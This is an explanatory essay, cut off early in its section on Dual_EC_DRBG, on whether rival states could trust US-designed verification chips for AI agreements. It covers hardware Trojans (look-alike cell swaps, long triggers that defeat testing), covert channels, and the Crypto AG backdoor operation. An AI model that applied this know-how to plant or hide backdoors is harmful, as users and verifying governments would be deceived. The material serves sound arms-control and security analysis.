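# Rigged Security Products and Foreign Trust in US Verification Chips

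## Why a security device made by another state is hard to trust

A verification chip is hardware, in or beside an AI chip, that produces evidence that another state can check about where the AI chip is or what it is computing. AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed that rival governments use verification chips to police a future agreement on AI, roughly as inspectors use radiation detectors to police agreements on nuclear weapons. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the first verification chips would probably be American too. Other states would have some reason to hesitate before relying on them, because intelligence agencies, including American ones, have secretly weakened security products that foreign governments bought and depended on. A hidden weakness of this kind, called a backdoor, lets anyone who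 knows about it defeat the product's security.

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of AI training runs, and a chip designed in California is to run in Chinese data centres and report on its own use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on AI risk, suggest treating verification as a question about these two governments, and they assume that any cheating would come from well-resourced states. China would have to believe that the chip does only its agreed job, which means that it does not send Chinese models or data abroad and that nobody in Washington can turn it off. The United States would have to believe the readings, although they come from a building that Chinese staff run. Neither belief follows from the other, because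 a chip that leaks nothing may still give false readings, and one that reports accurately to American inspectors may also report much more than China agreed to.

### What the chip would do

The proposals build on security features that ordinary products already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes how these features work together. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with an approved version of its system software, so inspectors know which software is writing the messages. Together, the key and secure boot allow attestation,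 in which the chip produces a signed statement about its identity, software or activity.

For an AI agreement, the statement might certify that a particular training program and dataset produced a particular model. It might also give the chip's location, which the chip can support by answering timed signals from servers at known places. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount, allocation and location of computing power among the things states could verify now or soon. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location, and could presumably also sign other kinds of false certificates.

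Some designs go further and enforce a limit. In one that Baker and colleagues discuss, a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation of compliance from the inspector. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes many redundant copies of a small checking circuit inside the chip, which require a licence tied to a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old licence. To the chip's owner, such a mechanism is a kill switch, a function that lets someone else disable the device remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds kill switches in four and on-chip verification in four. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let an executive council deactivate chips remotely if it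 could not verify compliance. Half of these proposals therefore openly include the remote shutdown that a host might fear, and the dispute is over who controls it.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argued that governing AI through chips requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors (CNAS 2024). Engineers could probably build chips that work without either, but a foreign buyer would still have to find out whether the chips it received were built that way.

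### Supplier, host and inspector

The supplier makes the equipment, the host has it running on its territory, and the inspector relies on its readings. When one state holds two of these roles, the risk depends on which two. If the United States is supplier and inspector and China is the host, the state that built the device has a motive to spy with it. If an American chip in an American data centre reports to Chinese inspectors, the United States is supplier and host and has a motive to fake compliance. A reciprocal agreement that relied on American chips on both sides would create both situations, with China in the weaker position each time.

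*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the two checks that follow from this, which arms-control specialists call equipment certification and equipment authentication. Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe to have in its facility and does not leak secrets or do anything undeclared. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment's reports are true and that nobody has altered it. (In ordinary computing, "authentication" usually means proving who one is.) Both sides want to know whether the device has the agreed functions and no others. The absence of other functions is much harder to establish, because a demonstration can show that a device measures what it should, but no number of demonstrations can show that it does nothing else.

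Brotz also treats whichever party last had sole control of the equipment as its provider, regardless of who built it. By this rule, China becomes the provider of an American chip that has spent a month in a Chinese warehouse. The American inspector then has to worry that the chip was tampered with there, while China still has to worry about what the designers put in it.

Each check is fairly easy alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, observed that the difficulty arises when both sides need assurance, because each wants to be the last to handle the device. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, an inspecting side that brought its own measuring system had to send copies to the host country 30 days ahead, and the host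 could partly dismantle the equipment in an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which describes these rules, notes that this examination gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper.

MacArthur and colleagues proposed that both sides design the device together and build several copies. The host examines every copy. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one more home to pull apart, so a host that had rigged the copies would run a real risk of discovery. They conceded that nobody yet understood well how random selection would work in practice. They also wanted each side to refuse any "black box", an element it did not fully understand. A commercial AI chip breaks that rule because its maker guards the design as its main asset.

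### Where someone can rig a product

A buyer who thinks of rigging as something that happens in a factory is watching one door out of seven.

- Ownership of the maker: an agency that secretly owns or controls the company can have the whole product built to its wishes.
- The published standard: a weakness written into a common specification turns up in products whose makers acted honestly.
- A numerical parameter: some cryptographic methods rely on a fixed constant, and whoever chose it in a special way can undo the protection.
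- The circuit design: an employee, an outside supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a compromised design tool can add a function before anyone makes the chip.
- Manufacture: someone at the factory, or at the firm that makes its templates, can alter an honest design.
- Shipment: an agency can intercept a finished device on its way to the customer and change it.
- Later updates: whoever holds the key that signs new firmware, the software built into a device, can change its behaviour years after the customer tested it.

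A customer who takes a sample apart and compares it with the design may find changes made during manufacture or shipment, but the comparison cannot reveal a flaw in the design itself. Baker and colleagues argue that when the inspector does not trust the hardware designers, someone must check both that the chip matches its design and that the design is clean. Most commercial security work can rely on at least one honest party in the supply chain. Baker and colleagues assume a government that has coordinated the designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the inspector, and several of the security experts they interviewed said this was far from the threats they usually consider. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to study a milder form of the problem. Its *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for the severity of attacks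 in which people at different stages work together.

### Why outside testing seldom finds a deliberate weakness

To test a device from outside, a tester feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. This works fairly well against accidental faults, which turn up in ordinary use, but whoever plants a deliberate weakness chooses when it turns up. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for chip testing, describes an encryption circuit with a hidden addition that activates when three particular bytes arrive in sequence and then leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 2^24 cycles, or one in 17 million. A fast chip runs that many cycles in well under a second, and a tester who happened to be recording the status light might catch the leak. But each extra byte in the trigger makes a chance hit 256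 times less likely. With a 16-byte trigger, the odds are 1 in 2^128, and a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need on the order of 10^22 years.

Other weaknesses have no trigger for a tester to find. For example, someone can choose a cryptographic constant so that they know a secret relationship behind it. That person can then read the traffic, even though the device passes every test of correct output.

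The hidden circuit in the *VeriChat* example is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. Since a good trigger defeats testing by input, the obvious alternative is to open the chip and inspect it. Laboratories grind and etch a sample, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) tested the limits of this method on published images of four chips whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Designers assemble such chips from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a small logical operation. All four libraries contained cells that perform different operations but look identical or nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0. The 28-nanometre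 library had five pairs that the paper's measure could not distinguish.

Dorschel and colleagues then took the design of a small open-source processor and swapped cells for their look-alikes, two in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. After the swap, the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a restricted operation always allowed it. They did not manufacture the altered chips, and they concede that this Trojan would become evident once an ordinary program tried a restricted operation and that a stealthier one would need a trigger and many more swaps.

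Their results also help defenders. Their improved comparison method caught every Trojan in an earlier public test set, and barring the nine look-alike cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 per cent. In their study, however, the attacker tampers with the files after an honest designer has finished, so these results are little help to a Chinese buyer who suspects the designer. Current AI chips also use much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink.

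Inspection of this kind also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a supplier has rigged a fraction f of the chips and the buyer destroys k of them at random, the chance of including at least one rigged chip is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one chip in a thousand is rigged, the buyer must destroy about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, those chips would cost about $90 million, and the buyer must still recognise the rigged chip under the microscope.

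Checking the design before manufacture avoids that expense, but the tools are weak. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes software that plants Trojan-like circuits in designs of realistic size. Representative state-of-the-art machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Monitoring a chip while it runs looks better in small trials. The system in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) sits between a processor and its memory, and it caught every potential Trojan activation in its test without false alarms. However, the test covered only one small experimental processor, and users would also have to trust the checker.

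*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommended layering several. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, add that nobody can patch such flaws once the chips are in use, and take the finding as a reason to design monitors without any processor that both sides must trust. Some nuclear-verification researchers use parts large enough to see. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system that replaces digital electronics with about 500 centimetre-scale resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. Nobody can build an AI chip that way, though the approach might partly work for a separate monitoring device.

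Suspicion of rigging can do damage even when no device has been rigged. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that states might consider subversion so likely that mutual verification becomes unworkable. As a last resort, it suggests that a state could switch off its AI chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, but the state would then lose all the economic value of running them.

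### What the cases can show

The documented cases bear on different parts of this problem. Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher firm that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, can show what control of the maker allows and whether suspicion kept customers away. Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakened generator of the unpredictable numbers from which secret keys are made, was part of an international standard, and the case concerns both the standard and the generator's parameter. An unknown party changed that parameter in firewalls made by the American company Juniper, which can show whether the makers of a backdoor can keep others from using it. Two refusals of US-designed security technology can show what buyers do when they suspect a product but cannot prove anything. Arms-control monitoring equipment, some of which could spy and some of which did, is the nearest precedent for a device that a host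 must admit from a rival. Nvidia's chips in China are the current case, in which the supplier denies that there is a backdoor and the customer has to decide how far to believe it.

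## Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher firm owned by the CIA and West German intelligence

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, made cipher machines that governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. From June 1970 it was owned in equal shares by the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, and from 1994 by the CIA alone. The machines appeared to customers to work properly, because they encrypted messages that the recipient's machine could then decrypt. But the owners could also read the encrypted messages of many customers.

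Much of the story comes from *MINERVA*, an internal CIA history named after the agency's code name for the firm. Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) revealed its contents in the Washington Post on 11 February 2020, as part of a joint project with German and Swiss television. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the country's intelligence services, later obtained a copy. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the history as authentic but notes that the passages on Switzerland are often vague and sometimes wrong. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* gives the fullest public account of the machines and the customers. The museum advised the journalists and worked from the same CIA history and from German documents. The success figures therefore come from the agencies that ran the operation, which had little reason to understate them.

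### From a private understanding to a secret purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded the firm, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US government the rights to a portable cipher machine. A government contractor built about 140,000 of them. After the war, American and British codebreakers could read most countries' traffic, largely because most countries used Hagelin's equipment. His next model, the CX-52, threatened that access because its wheels advanced irregularly and could be interchanged, which defeated every existing method of attack on his machines.

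In January 1950 William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's since 1937, proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the new model, in return for $700,000. A government committee rejected the plan because its members did not trust Hagelin, and rejected a revised version in June 1951. Hagelin acted as though they had accepted. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency founded that year, reviewed the arrangement with him several times, but neither side put it in writing. He broke it in 1957, when unsold stock was piling up, by secretly selling 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list.

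Hagelin then made a written licence agreement on 10 November 1960, this time with the CIA. He could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, but had to follow a chart attached to the agreement for sales to everyone else. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. In 1967 the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company together with the Germans, and Hagelin told the CIA. After two years of hesitation the Americans joined the Germans and shut the French out. On 4 June 1970 the BND bought the shares for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and on 12 June it passed half of them to the CIA, which paid half the cost. The partners called the operation Thesaurus and, from 1987, Rubicon.

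By the early 1990s the BND feared exposure, faced bills for a firm that no longer made much money, and disliked helping the Americans spy on Germany's European partners. The CIA bought out the BND's share for $17.1 million and became sole owner on 30 June 1994. In January 2018 the CIA sold the international part of the business to a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, and the Swiss part to three members of the company's board. Linde may well not have known that the CIA owned the firm, but the Swiss government still suspended his company's export licences around the time the secret ownership was exposed. By July 2020 his company was preparing to dismiss 83 of its 85 staff.

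### Who appeared to own the firm

Hagelin had set up the ownership structure to save tax, and the CIA and the BND reused it. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and a local law firm's entity appeared as the holding company's owner. Actual ownership lay in bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them, so no public register recorded a sale. For the 1970 purchase, a West German federal property office that the BND used for covert payments sent the money to a Munich trust company, which bought the rights. The lawyers thought the trust company was the owner, while the trust company thought the property office was. The BND gave the CIA its half in a separate memorandum, so the trust company did not know the Americans were involved.

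If anyone got through all this, Siemens, the German electronics company, would pretend to be the owner. This was believable because Siemens people sat on an advisory board to Crypto AG and the firm had recruited its chief executive, Heinz Wagner, from Siemens. The head of Motorola, the American company that built some of the electronics, was also told that Siemens owned the firm and that the CIA and NSA supplied the designs. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring note in *Operation Rubicon* that the secret was also kept from the firm's own employees. Around 2000 its chief executive, Armin Huber, even cited the Liechtenstein holding as evidence that no third party could be involved.

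A large American chip designer with public shareholders could hardly be bought this way. But several of the techniques described below were used before 1970, while Hagelin still owned the company and merely cooperated with intelligence agencies. According to Crypto Museum, Western services also had some control over Philips, Siemens, Motorola and about a dozen other makers of cipher equipment without owning them. Typically an agency visited a new firm and offered help with algorithms and export licences if the firm made its equipment breakable.

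### How the agencies weakened the machines

At first the Americans mostly kept strong machines away from countries whose messages they wanted to read. When Brazil bought CX-52s that used a random tape, a method nobody can break if the user handles it properly, Hagelin persuaded it to swap them for a model that the NSA could break. The security of a mechanical machine also depended on how the operator set it up, so in 1963 the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the manuals to give different customers different instructions for secure operation. A clerk who followed his manual exactly might therefore be making the machine weaker, and no examination of the hardware would have revealed the problem.

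Electronics made a subtler method possible. Many electronic cipher machines rely on shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the machine reads off the leftmost bit, moves the others one place to the left and fills the empty cell on the right with a new bit. The new bit is 1 if the sum of the bits in certain cells is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if four cells start with 1000 and the new bit depends on the two leftmost, the register produces 100010011010111 and then repeats. The sender's machine adds such a stream to the message bit by bit, and the recipient's machine generates the same stream from the same secret starting bits and removes it.

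A sixteen-cell shift register, with a good choice of which cells to add, produces a stream that looks random and runs for 65,535 bits before it repeats. But anyone who gets 32 consecutive bits of the stream can work out the rule and everything that follows. Getting them is often easy, because an eavesdropper who can guess part of a message, such as a standard opening, can subtract the guess from the intercepted text to recover the machine's stream for that stretch. Designers try to prevent this, called a known-plaintext attack, by combining several registers in complicated ways. The machine's strength therefore depends on how the designer combines them, which a customer sees only as a circuit diagram, if at all. Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, found a design whose output looked random but that the agency could attack with computers built for the purpose.

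Jenks tried the idea first on the mechanical CX-52. Some settings of that machine produced a stream that repeated after a short time, a flaw that a competent customer might notice. Jenks lengthened the cycle but made the wheels' motion predictable to anyone who knew the trick, a flaw that customers could not detect. Hagelin knew this and kept quiet. Crypto AG advertised the result, the CX-52M, as the more secure version, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

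The H-460 was the firm's first electronic machine. The NSA delivered its logic in March 1965, but the company's engineers had almost no experience with electronics and did not finish the device until 1970. The Italian Army ordered 280 and sent the first 82 back because they kept failing. The HC-500 series followed in 1977 and ran an NSA algorithm as software on a Motorola microprocessor. In the portable version, the HC-520, the algorithm was stored in three memory chips, and an engineer could change the cipher by unsoldering them and fitting new ones. This made repairs easier for both the company and its customers when customers later complained.

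Crypto Museum knows of only one model that transmitted its key. The CSE-280, a speech encryption device, hid the key in the signal that two machines exchanged to synchronise at the start of a call. This is a covert channel, a way to send hidden information inside messages that look legitimate. In all the other machines, the backdoor was a cipher somewhat weaker than it seemed, and Crypto AG's owners still needed a great deal of computing power to use it.

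### What the agencies could read

Crypto AG supplied 80 to 90 per cent of the world market for cipher equipment in the 1970s. Dobson et al. put the number of countries that bought from it over the years at more than 60, Kornbluh (2020) of the National Security Archive at more than 100, and the Washington Post at more than 120. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29 per cent or less. By the end of the decade it could read 82 per cent of the traffic from Hagelin's older mechanical machines, half of the traffic from the CX-52, and 96 per cent of the traffic from the electronic machines, whose logic the agencies had influenced. By comparison, it expected to read about 7 per cent of the traffic from new machines made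 by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies never managed to control. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80 to 90 per cent of everything Iran sent. Sales to customers paid for the operation, and the BND used its share of the profits to finance others. The firm had about $20 million in cash around 1980.

The list of countries entitled to secure machines initially covered all of NATO plus Sweden and Switzerland, but the NSA gradually removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium over German objections. According to a former BND officer, the Americans changed some of the algorithms after the Germans left the partnership in 1994, and the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them. The CIA maintained that it went on sharing the results as agreed.

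A backdoor that consists of a weak cipher does not stay private. West Germany's codebreakers had no supercomputer until 1985 but seem to have done as well as the NSA through clever programming. Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* uses the German role to challenge the idea that the English-speaking countries dominated this kind of spying. Dutch naval intelligence could also read messages from some of the machines, as could the members of Maximator, an alliance of Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The sources contain no named example of a hostile service that found its own way in, but such a service would have had good reason to keep its success secret.

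### What customers did when they found a flaw

Several governments discovered that their machines were weak, complained, and kept buying from Crypto AG. The table lists five of these cases, based on Crypto Museum's account.

| When | Customer and machine | What the firm supplied | Could the NSA still read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt, H-460 | New logic, different for each customer | Yes, with more computing |
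| By 1976 | Syria, CSE-280 speech encryptor | Sound logic from the firm's head of research | No |
| 1978 | Egypt, T-450 teleprinter encryptor | An NSA repair, chosen over a sound one by a company engineer | Yes, with more computing |
| 1978 | Yugoslavia, MCC-314 bulk encryptor | The engineers' own repair, delivered before the NSA's was ready | Probably not |
| 1979 | Argentina, HC-500 | An NSA repair | Yes, with considerably more computing |

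Complaining to Crypto AG helped, but customers couldn't tell how much. Syria got a secure machine because an honest engineer happened to handle its complaint, while Egypt got one whose weakness was better hidden. Each new version withstood the attack the customer had found, but checking for others would have required about as much skill as the NSA had. Customers' requests for repairs also gave the agencies another chance to put their own algorithm into the machine.

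Argentina's navy found the HC-500's weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner, the chief executive, to Buenos Aires. The country's military rulers were then drugging prisoners and throwing them out of aeroplanes, and Wagner feared the same treatment. One of his engineers had already discovered the flaw in February, and an NSA mathematician had designed new logic to fix it. Wagner offered the fix on the spot, and the Argentines accepted. According to Crypto Museum, their real aim was to use the weakness against neighbouring countries that had the same machines, and they wanted the firm to promise not to warn those countries.

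Three years later Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands, using HC-500 machines that the firm had repaired in 1979 and 1981. After the war the Argentines learned that foreign intelligence had read their traffic. This time Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the owners had installed as the firm's scientific adviser, had to fly to Buenos Aires. The Argentines had also been using two voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from an American firm, Datotek. Both were insecure analogue devices that disguised speech without turning it into encrypted digits. Widman blamed the scramblers and said that the HC-500 was properly digital and, falsely, that nobody had broken it. After a long argument the Argentines believed him and kept buying from Crypto AG.

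Neither Widman nor the Argentines knew the whole story. The NSA had refused to help the British, and the Dutch Navy had shown British codebreakers how to read messages from both the Datotek and the Crypto AG equipment. Widman's lie worked because most of it was true. The Argentines knew from their losses that something had leaked, and he gave them a real cause that was enough to explain it. They had no independent way to find out whether there was a second one.

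Changing suppliers helped customers less than they might expect. When Chile threatened to buy from Datotek, Widman told its officials that Datotek would not get an export licence. He could safely say this because the NSA influenced the decision. He also promised them a cipher made exclusively for Chile, and they stayed. Egypt switched to Mils Elektronik, an Austrian firm that the BND controlled, though Crypto Museum is unsure how much this mattered because most of the firm's machines used random tape. Turkey distrusted a Siemens machine and wanted the one that Siemens and Philips had built for NATO. With help from the NSA and Dutch intelligence, Philips delivered a machine that looked like the NATO model but was the Siemens one inside. Gretag sold machines whose messages the agencies mostly could not read. When Libya bought them, Crypto AG responded with lower prices and slander campaigns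 against Gretag's equipment. Governments had little besides reputation to help them choose between the two Swiss firms, and the agencies were trying to influence it.

### The engineers who kept improving the machines

Almost nobody at Crypto AG knew who owned it, and the engineers tried to build good ciphers. This was a constant nuisance to the owners. Jürg Spörndli, the engineer behind the sound repair for Egypt, also discovered in 1979 that he could break the HC-500 with only 100 characters of known text, at a time when the firm had sold more than 1,700 of the machines. Peter Frutiger, head of research, replaced the logic in the Syrian speech encryptor, and the NSA lost Syria's traffic. Wagner dismissed him on 10 March 1977, against the advice of the NSA, which thought a resentful ex-employee more dangerous than a disobedient one. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known everything, had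 cooperated, and had left for reasons of conscience.)

Mengia Caflisch joined Crypto AG in 1978 and soon broke the HC-500 logic that the NSA had just repaired. She then designed a data encryptor, the HC-740, that the NSA could not read. By the time the agency had a weaker chip ready, production was too far along to stop, and Crypto AG shipped fifty machines with the strong encryption. The owners accepted this because the buyers were banks.

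The agencies' lasting solution was Widman, who worked at the firm for fifteen years and had the engineers' respect. He rewrote their sound designs into ones the agencies could break and persuaded them that the changes were necessary, though he sometimes refused to weaken machines for a particular customer. His case is mixed evidence on whether whistleblowers would expose a rigged chip. Many engineers noticed that management replaced good algorithms with worse ones from outside, and a few said so in public, but one trusted expert in the right position could give a technical reason for every change.

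### Hans Bühler and the inquiries that proved nothing

In 1977 Frutiger, Crypto AG's former head of research, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it advised them to get a suspect machine from a foreign customer, which took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove the accusation nor rule it out, even though Switzerland had its own cryptographers, a machine to examine and Frutiger's guidance on what to look for. The office had found a discrepancy between the circuitry and the user manual, so manipulation remained possible. Crypto Museum holds that the examination showed Frutiger's charges to be valid, but GPDel, which had the police files, describes a more doubtful result.

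In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the firm's best salesmen, on a visit to Tehran. Iran had long been a loyal customer, though its officials had previously questioned him about rumours that the Americans could read messages encrypted on the machines. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* describes the affair in detail. The charges included spying, bribery and illegal use of alcohol, but nothing about rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran probably wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Interrogators questioned Bühler three times a day for nine months. The BND paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half.

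Bühler knew nothing of the operation when he came home in January 1993. He began to ask questions, the company dismissed him in March, and he contacted Frutiger. A year later he accused the firm on Swiss and Austrian television, and a book on his case appeared at the same time. The police questioned him again, along with twenty current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could report anything about manipulation first-hand. The police traced the firm's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital but got no further, and in their final report of 3 May 1995 they conceded that they had not identified the owners. In July 1997, at the firm's request, they sent it a letter summarising the unsuccessful inquiry.

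The CIA had hoped to exhaust Bühler with a lawsuit, but he gave a newspaper interview in breach of a court order, which let the firm extract a settlement. He declared that his accusations had no foundation, and the firm paid part of his legal costs. He had already settled when the Baltimore Sun, the newspaper he had talked to, published its investigation on 10 December 1995. The Sun named Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer who had advised the firm while posing as a consultant, and had the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola that listed her as present. Crypto AG's chief executive blamed disgruntled employees for the allegations and called the rest pure invention. The minutes were genuine and the story was right, but the CIA kept the company for another 22 years. When the full account appeared in 2020, *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) remarked, "It's not new news," and linked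 to a 1995 story.

### Why the customers kept buying

Historians who have studied the operation attribute its long survival to the customers' political circumstances, their limited resources and the exceptional skill of a few people inside the firm. The cases above fit this explanation fairly well. Most customers lacked the mathematicians and factories to make their own machines, and most of the makers they could buy from were Western firms under Western export rules. Customers also had other concerns, and some worried more about a neighbour reading their messages than about a distant power doing so. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the former Eastern Bloc countries no longer wanted cipher machines from a power they distrusted, and they became a new market for Crypto AG.

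Wagner and above all Widman had the skill, which was probably the scarcest thing the operation needed. Two earlier candidates for Widman's role failed, one of them under the strain of keeping the secret. The operation depended heavily on a mathematician who could face a furious customer and lie plausibly. Without Widman it might well have collapsed, and the same poor and dependent customers might then have left.

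Some states avoided the firm or stopped buying from it. Miller reported that the Soviet Union and China were never customers because they suspected the firm's Western ties. Crypto Museum's list of targets includes neither, but it does include Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania. GPDel found that in 1988 Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain the firm's machines through third parties, perhaps more to study them than to protect their own traffic. The firm lost most of its Iraqi market after Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. By the late 1980s many other governments had begun to build their own equipment, helped by the public debate about cryptography that had grown since the 1970s. The firm had its first year without a profit in 1987.

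Crypto AG's survival after 1995 is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems. The company was struggling by then, and the CIA was channelling US government money into it, though this became harder as Swiss banks came under pressure over money laundering. A struggling firm without that money might have closed.

States that suspected Crypto AG's machines acted on that suspicion when they had their own cipher industry or the means to start one. The others complained and then bought again. China, the most likely host for a rival's verification chips, never bought from Crypto AG. The comparison is imperfect, because a cipher machine carries a state's most secret messages and a verification chip need not. But if states buy products they suspect because they have no alternative, a country that can make some of its own AI chips is more like Iraq in the 1980s, which had an alternative, than Argentina,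 which did not.

### What Switzerland knew

The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, opened its inquiry two days after Crypto AG's ownership was exposed in February 2020. It questioned 32 current and former officials and published its findings on 10 November. Its most useful evidence came from a converted wartime bunker where the intelligence service kept its most sensitive files. From the autumn of 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported "weak" machines along with strong ones. The service did not stop this, but collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the weak machines itself. It later obtained this information with American consent. The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for the firm's activities from then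 on.

When the police investigated in 1994, the intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign services stood behind the company. Its own minister did not know the truth, and none of his successors learned it until 2019. According to the CIA's history, as Crypto Museum relates it, an official in Swiss military intelligence assured the CIA that he could make any investigation come out clean. The GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police or that the police had deliberately looked away. It also found errors in the CIA's passages on Switzerland, so the assurance may have been a boast. Such interference was hardly needed for a clean result, because the intelligence service had withheld the foreign services' role from the police.

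Every check that the GPDel could confirm indicated that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. The committee credits the army's own cryptologists, who could test equipment, correct faults and influence the design because the supplier developed and built its machines in Switzerland. It stresses that the ability to check a cipher cannot be separated from the ability to break one. A less flattering explanation, which may also be true, is that Hagelin had insisted from the start that Switzerland and Sweden receive secure equipment, and the owners had good reason not to cheat the one government that could close them down. The Swiss were both the customer best equipped to check the machines and the host of the operation, and the record cannot show which of these protected them.

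A second firm did sell insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large companies. The defence ministry learned of this in the 2000s and closed the gaps. The GPDel did not name the firm, but on 25 November 2020 Swiss television identified it as Omnisec, which Crypto Museum lists among the companies the CIA owned. Omnisec had also bought Gretag's business in encryption for international bank transfers, just before the American telephone company AT&T bought Gretag in 1991. The CIA had pressed AT&T to buy Gretag because it wanted control of that encryption. Neither Gretag nor AT&T knew that the CIA already owned Omnisec.

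The GPDel recommended that the Swiss government buy no encryption from foreign suppliers, arguing that a government can do almost nothing to make a foreign supplier trustworthy. It also recommended that domestic suppliers let the government control the security-critical parts of development and production, and that the army keep enough cryptologists to judge what it buys. But Crypto AG and Omnisec were both Swiss firms. The committee added that a supplier should be demonstrably Swiss-owned, which the police had tried and failed for more than a year to verify for Crypto AG.

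According to the same report, officials deciding on export applications from Crypto AG's successors asked the government's cyber security delegate in March 2020 whether anyone could examine the machines for manipulation. He replied that an examination was possible but would take a great deal of time, would hardly yield reliable conclusions, and was unrealistic without the army's cryptologists. The defence ministry declined to provide them, and he advised the officials not to test the machines.

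## Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakened random number generator in an international standard

An agency that gets a weakness into a published standard can reach the customers of every company that follows it, whereas Crypto AG's owners could weaken only the machines that one company sold. The best documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator that the NSA supplied to American standards bodies. It appeared in standards from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, from ISO, its international counterpart, and from NIST. The formula uses two fixed points on a curve, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict everything the generator produces. Cryptographers generally believe that the NSA did keep it, but nobody outside the agency has shown this.

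### Why predicting random numbers breaks encryption

Modern encryption keeps only the key secret, and a key is a number that the computer picks at random. The computer collects a little randomness from unpredictable physical events inside the machine, and a formula uses it to generate as many numbers as the software needs. The formula works from an internal number called its state. At each step, it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. It adds no randomness, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

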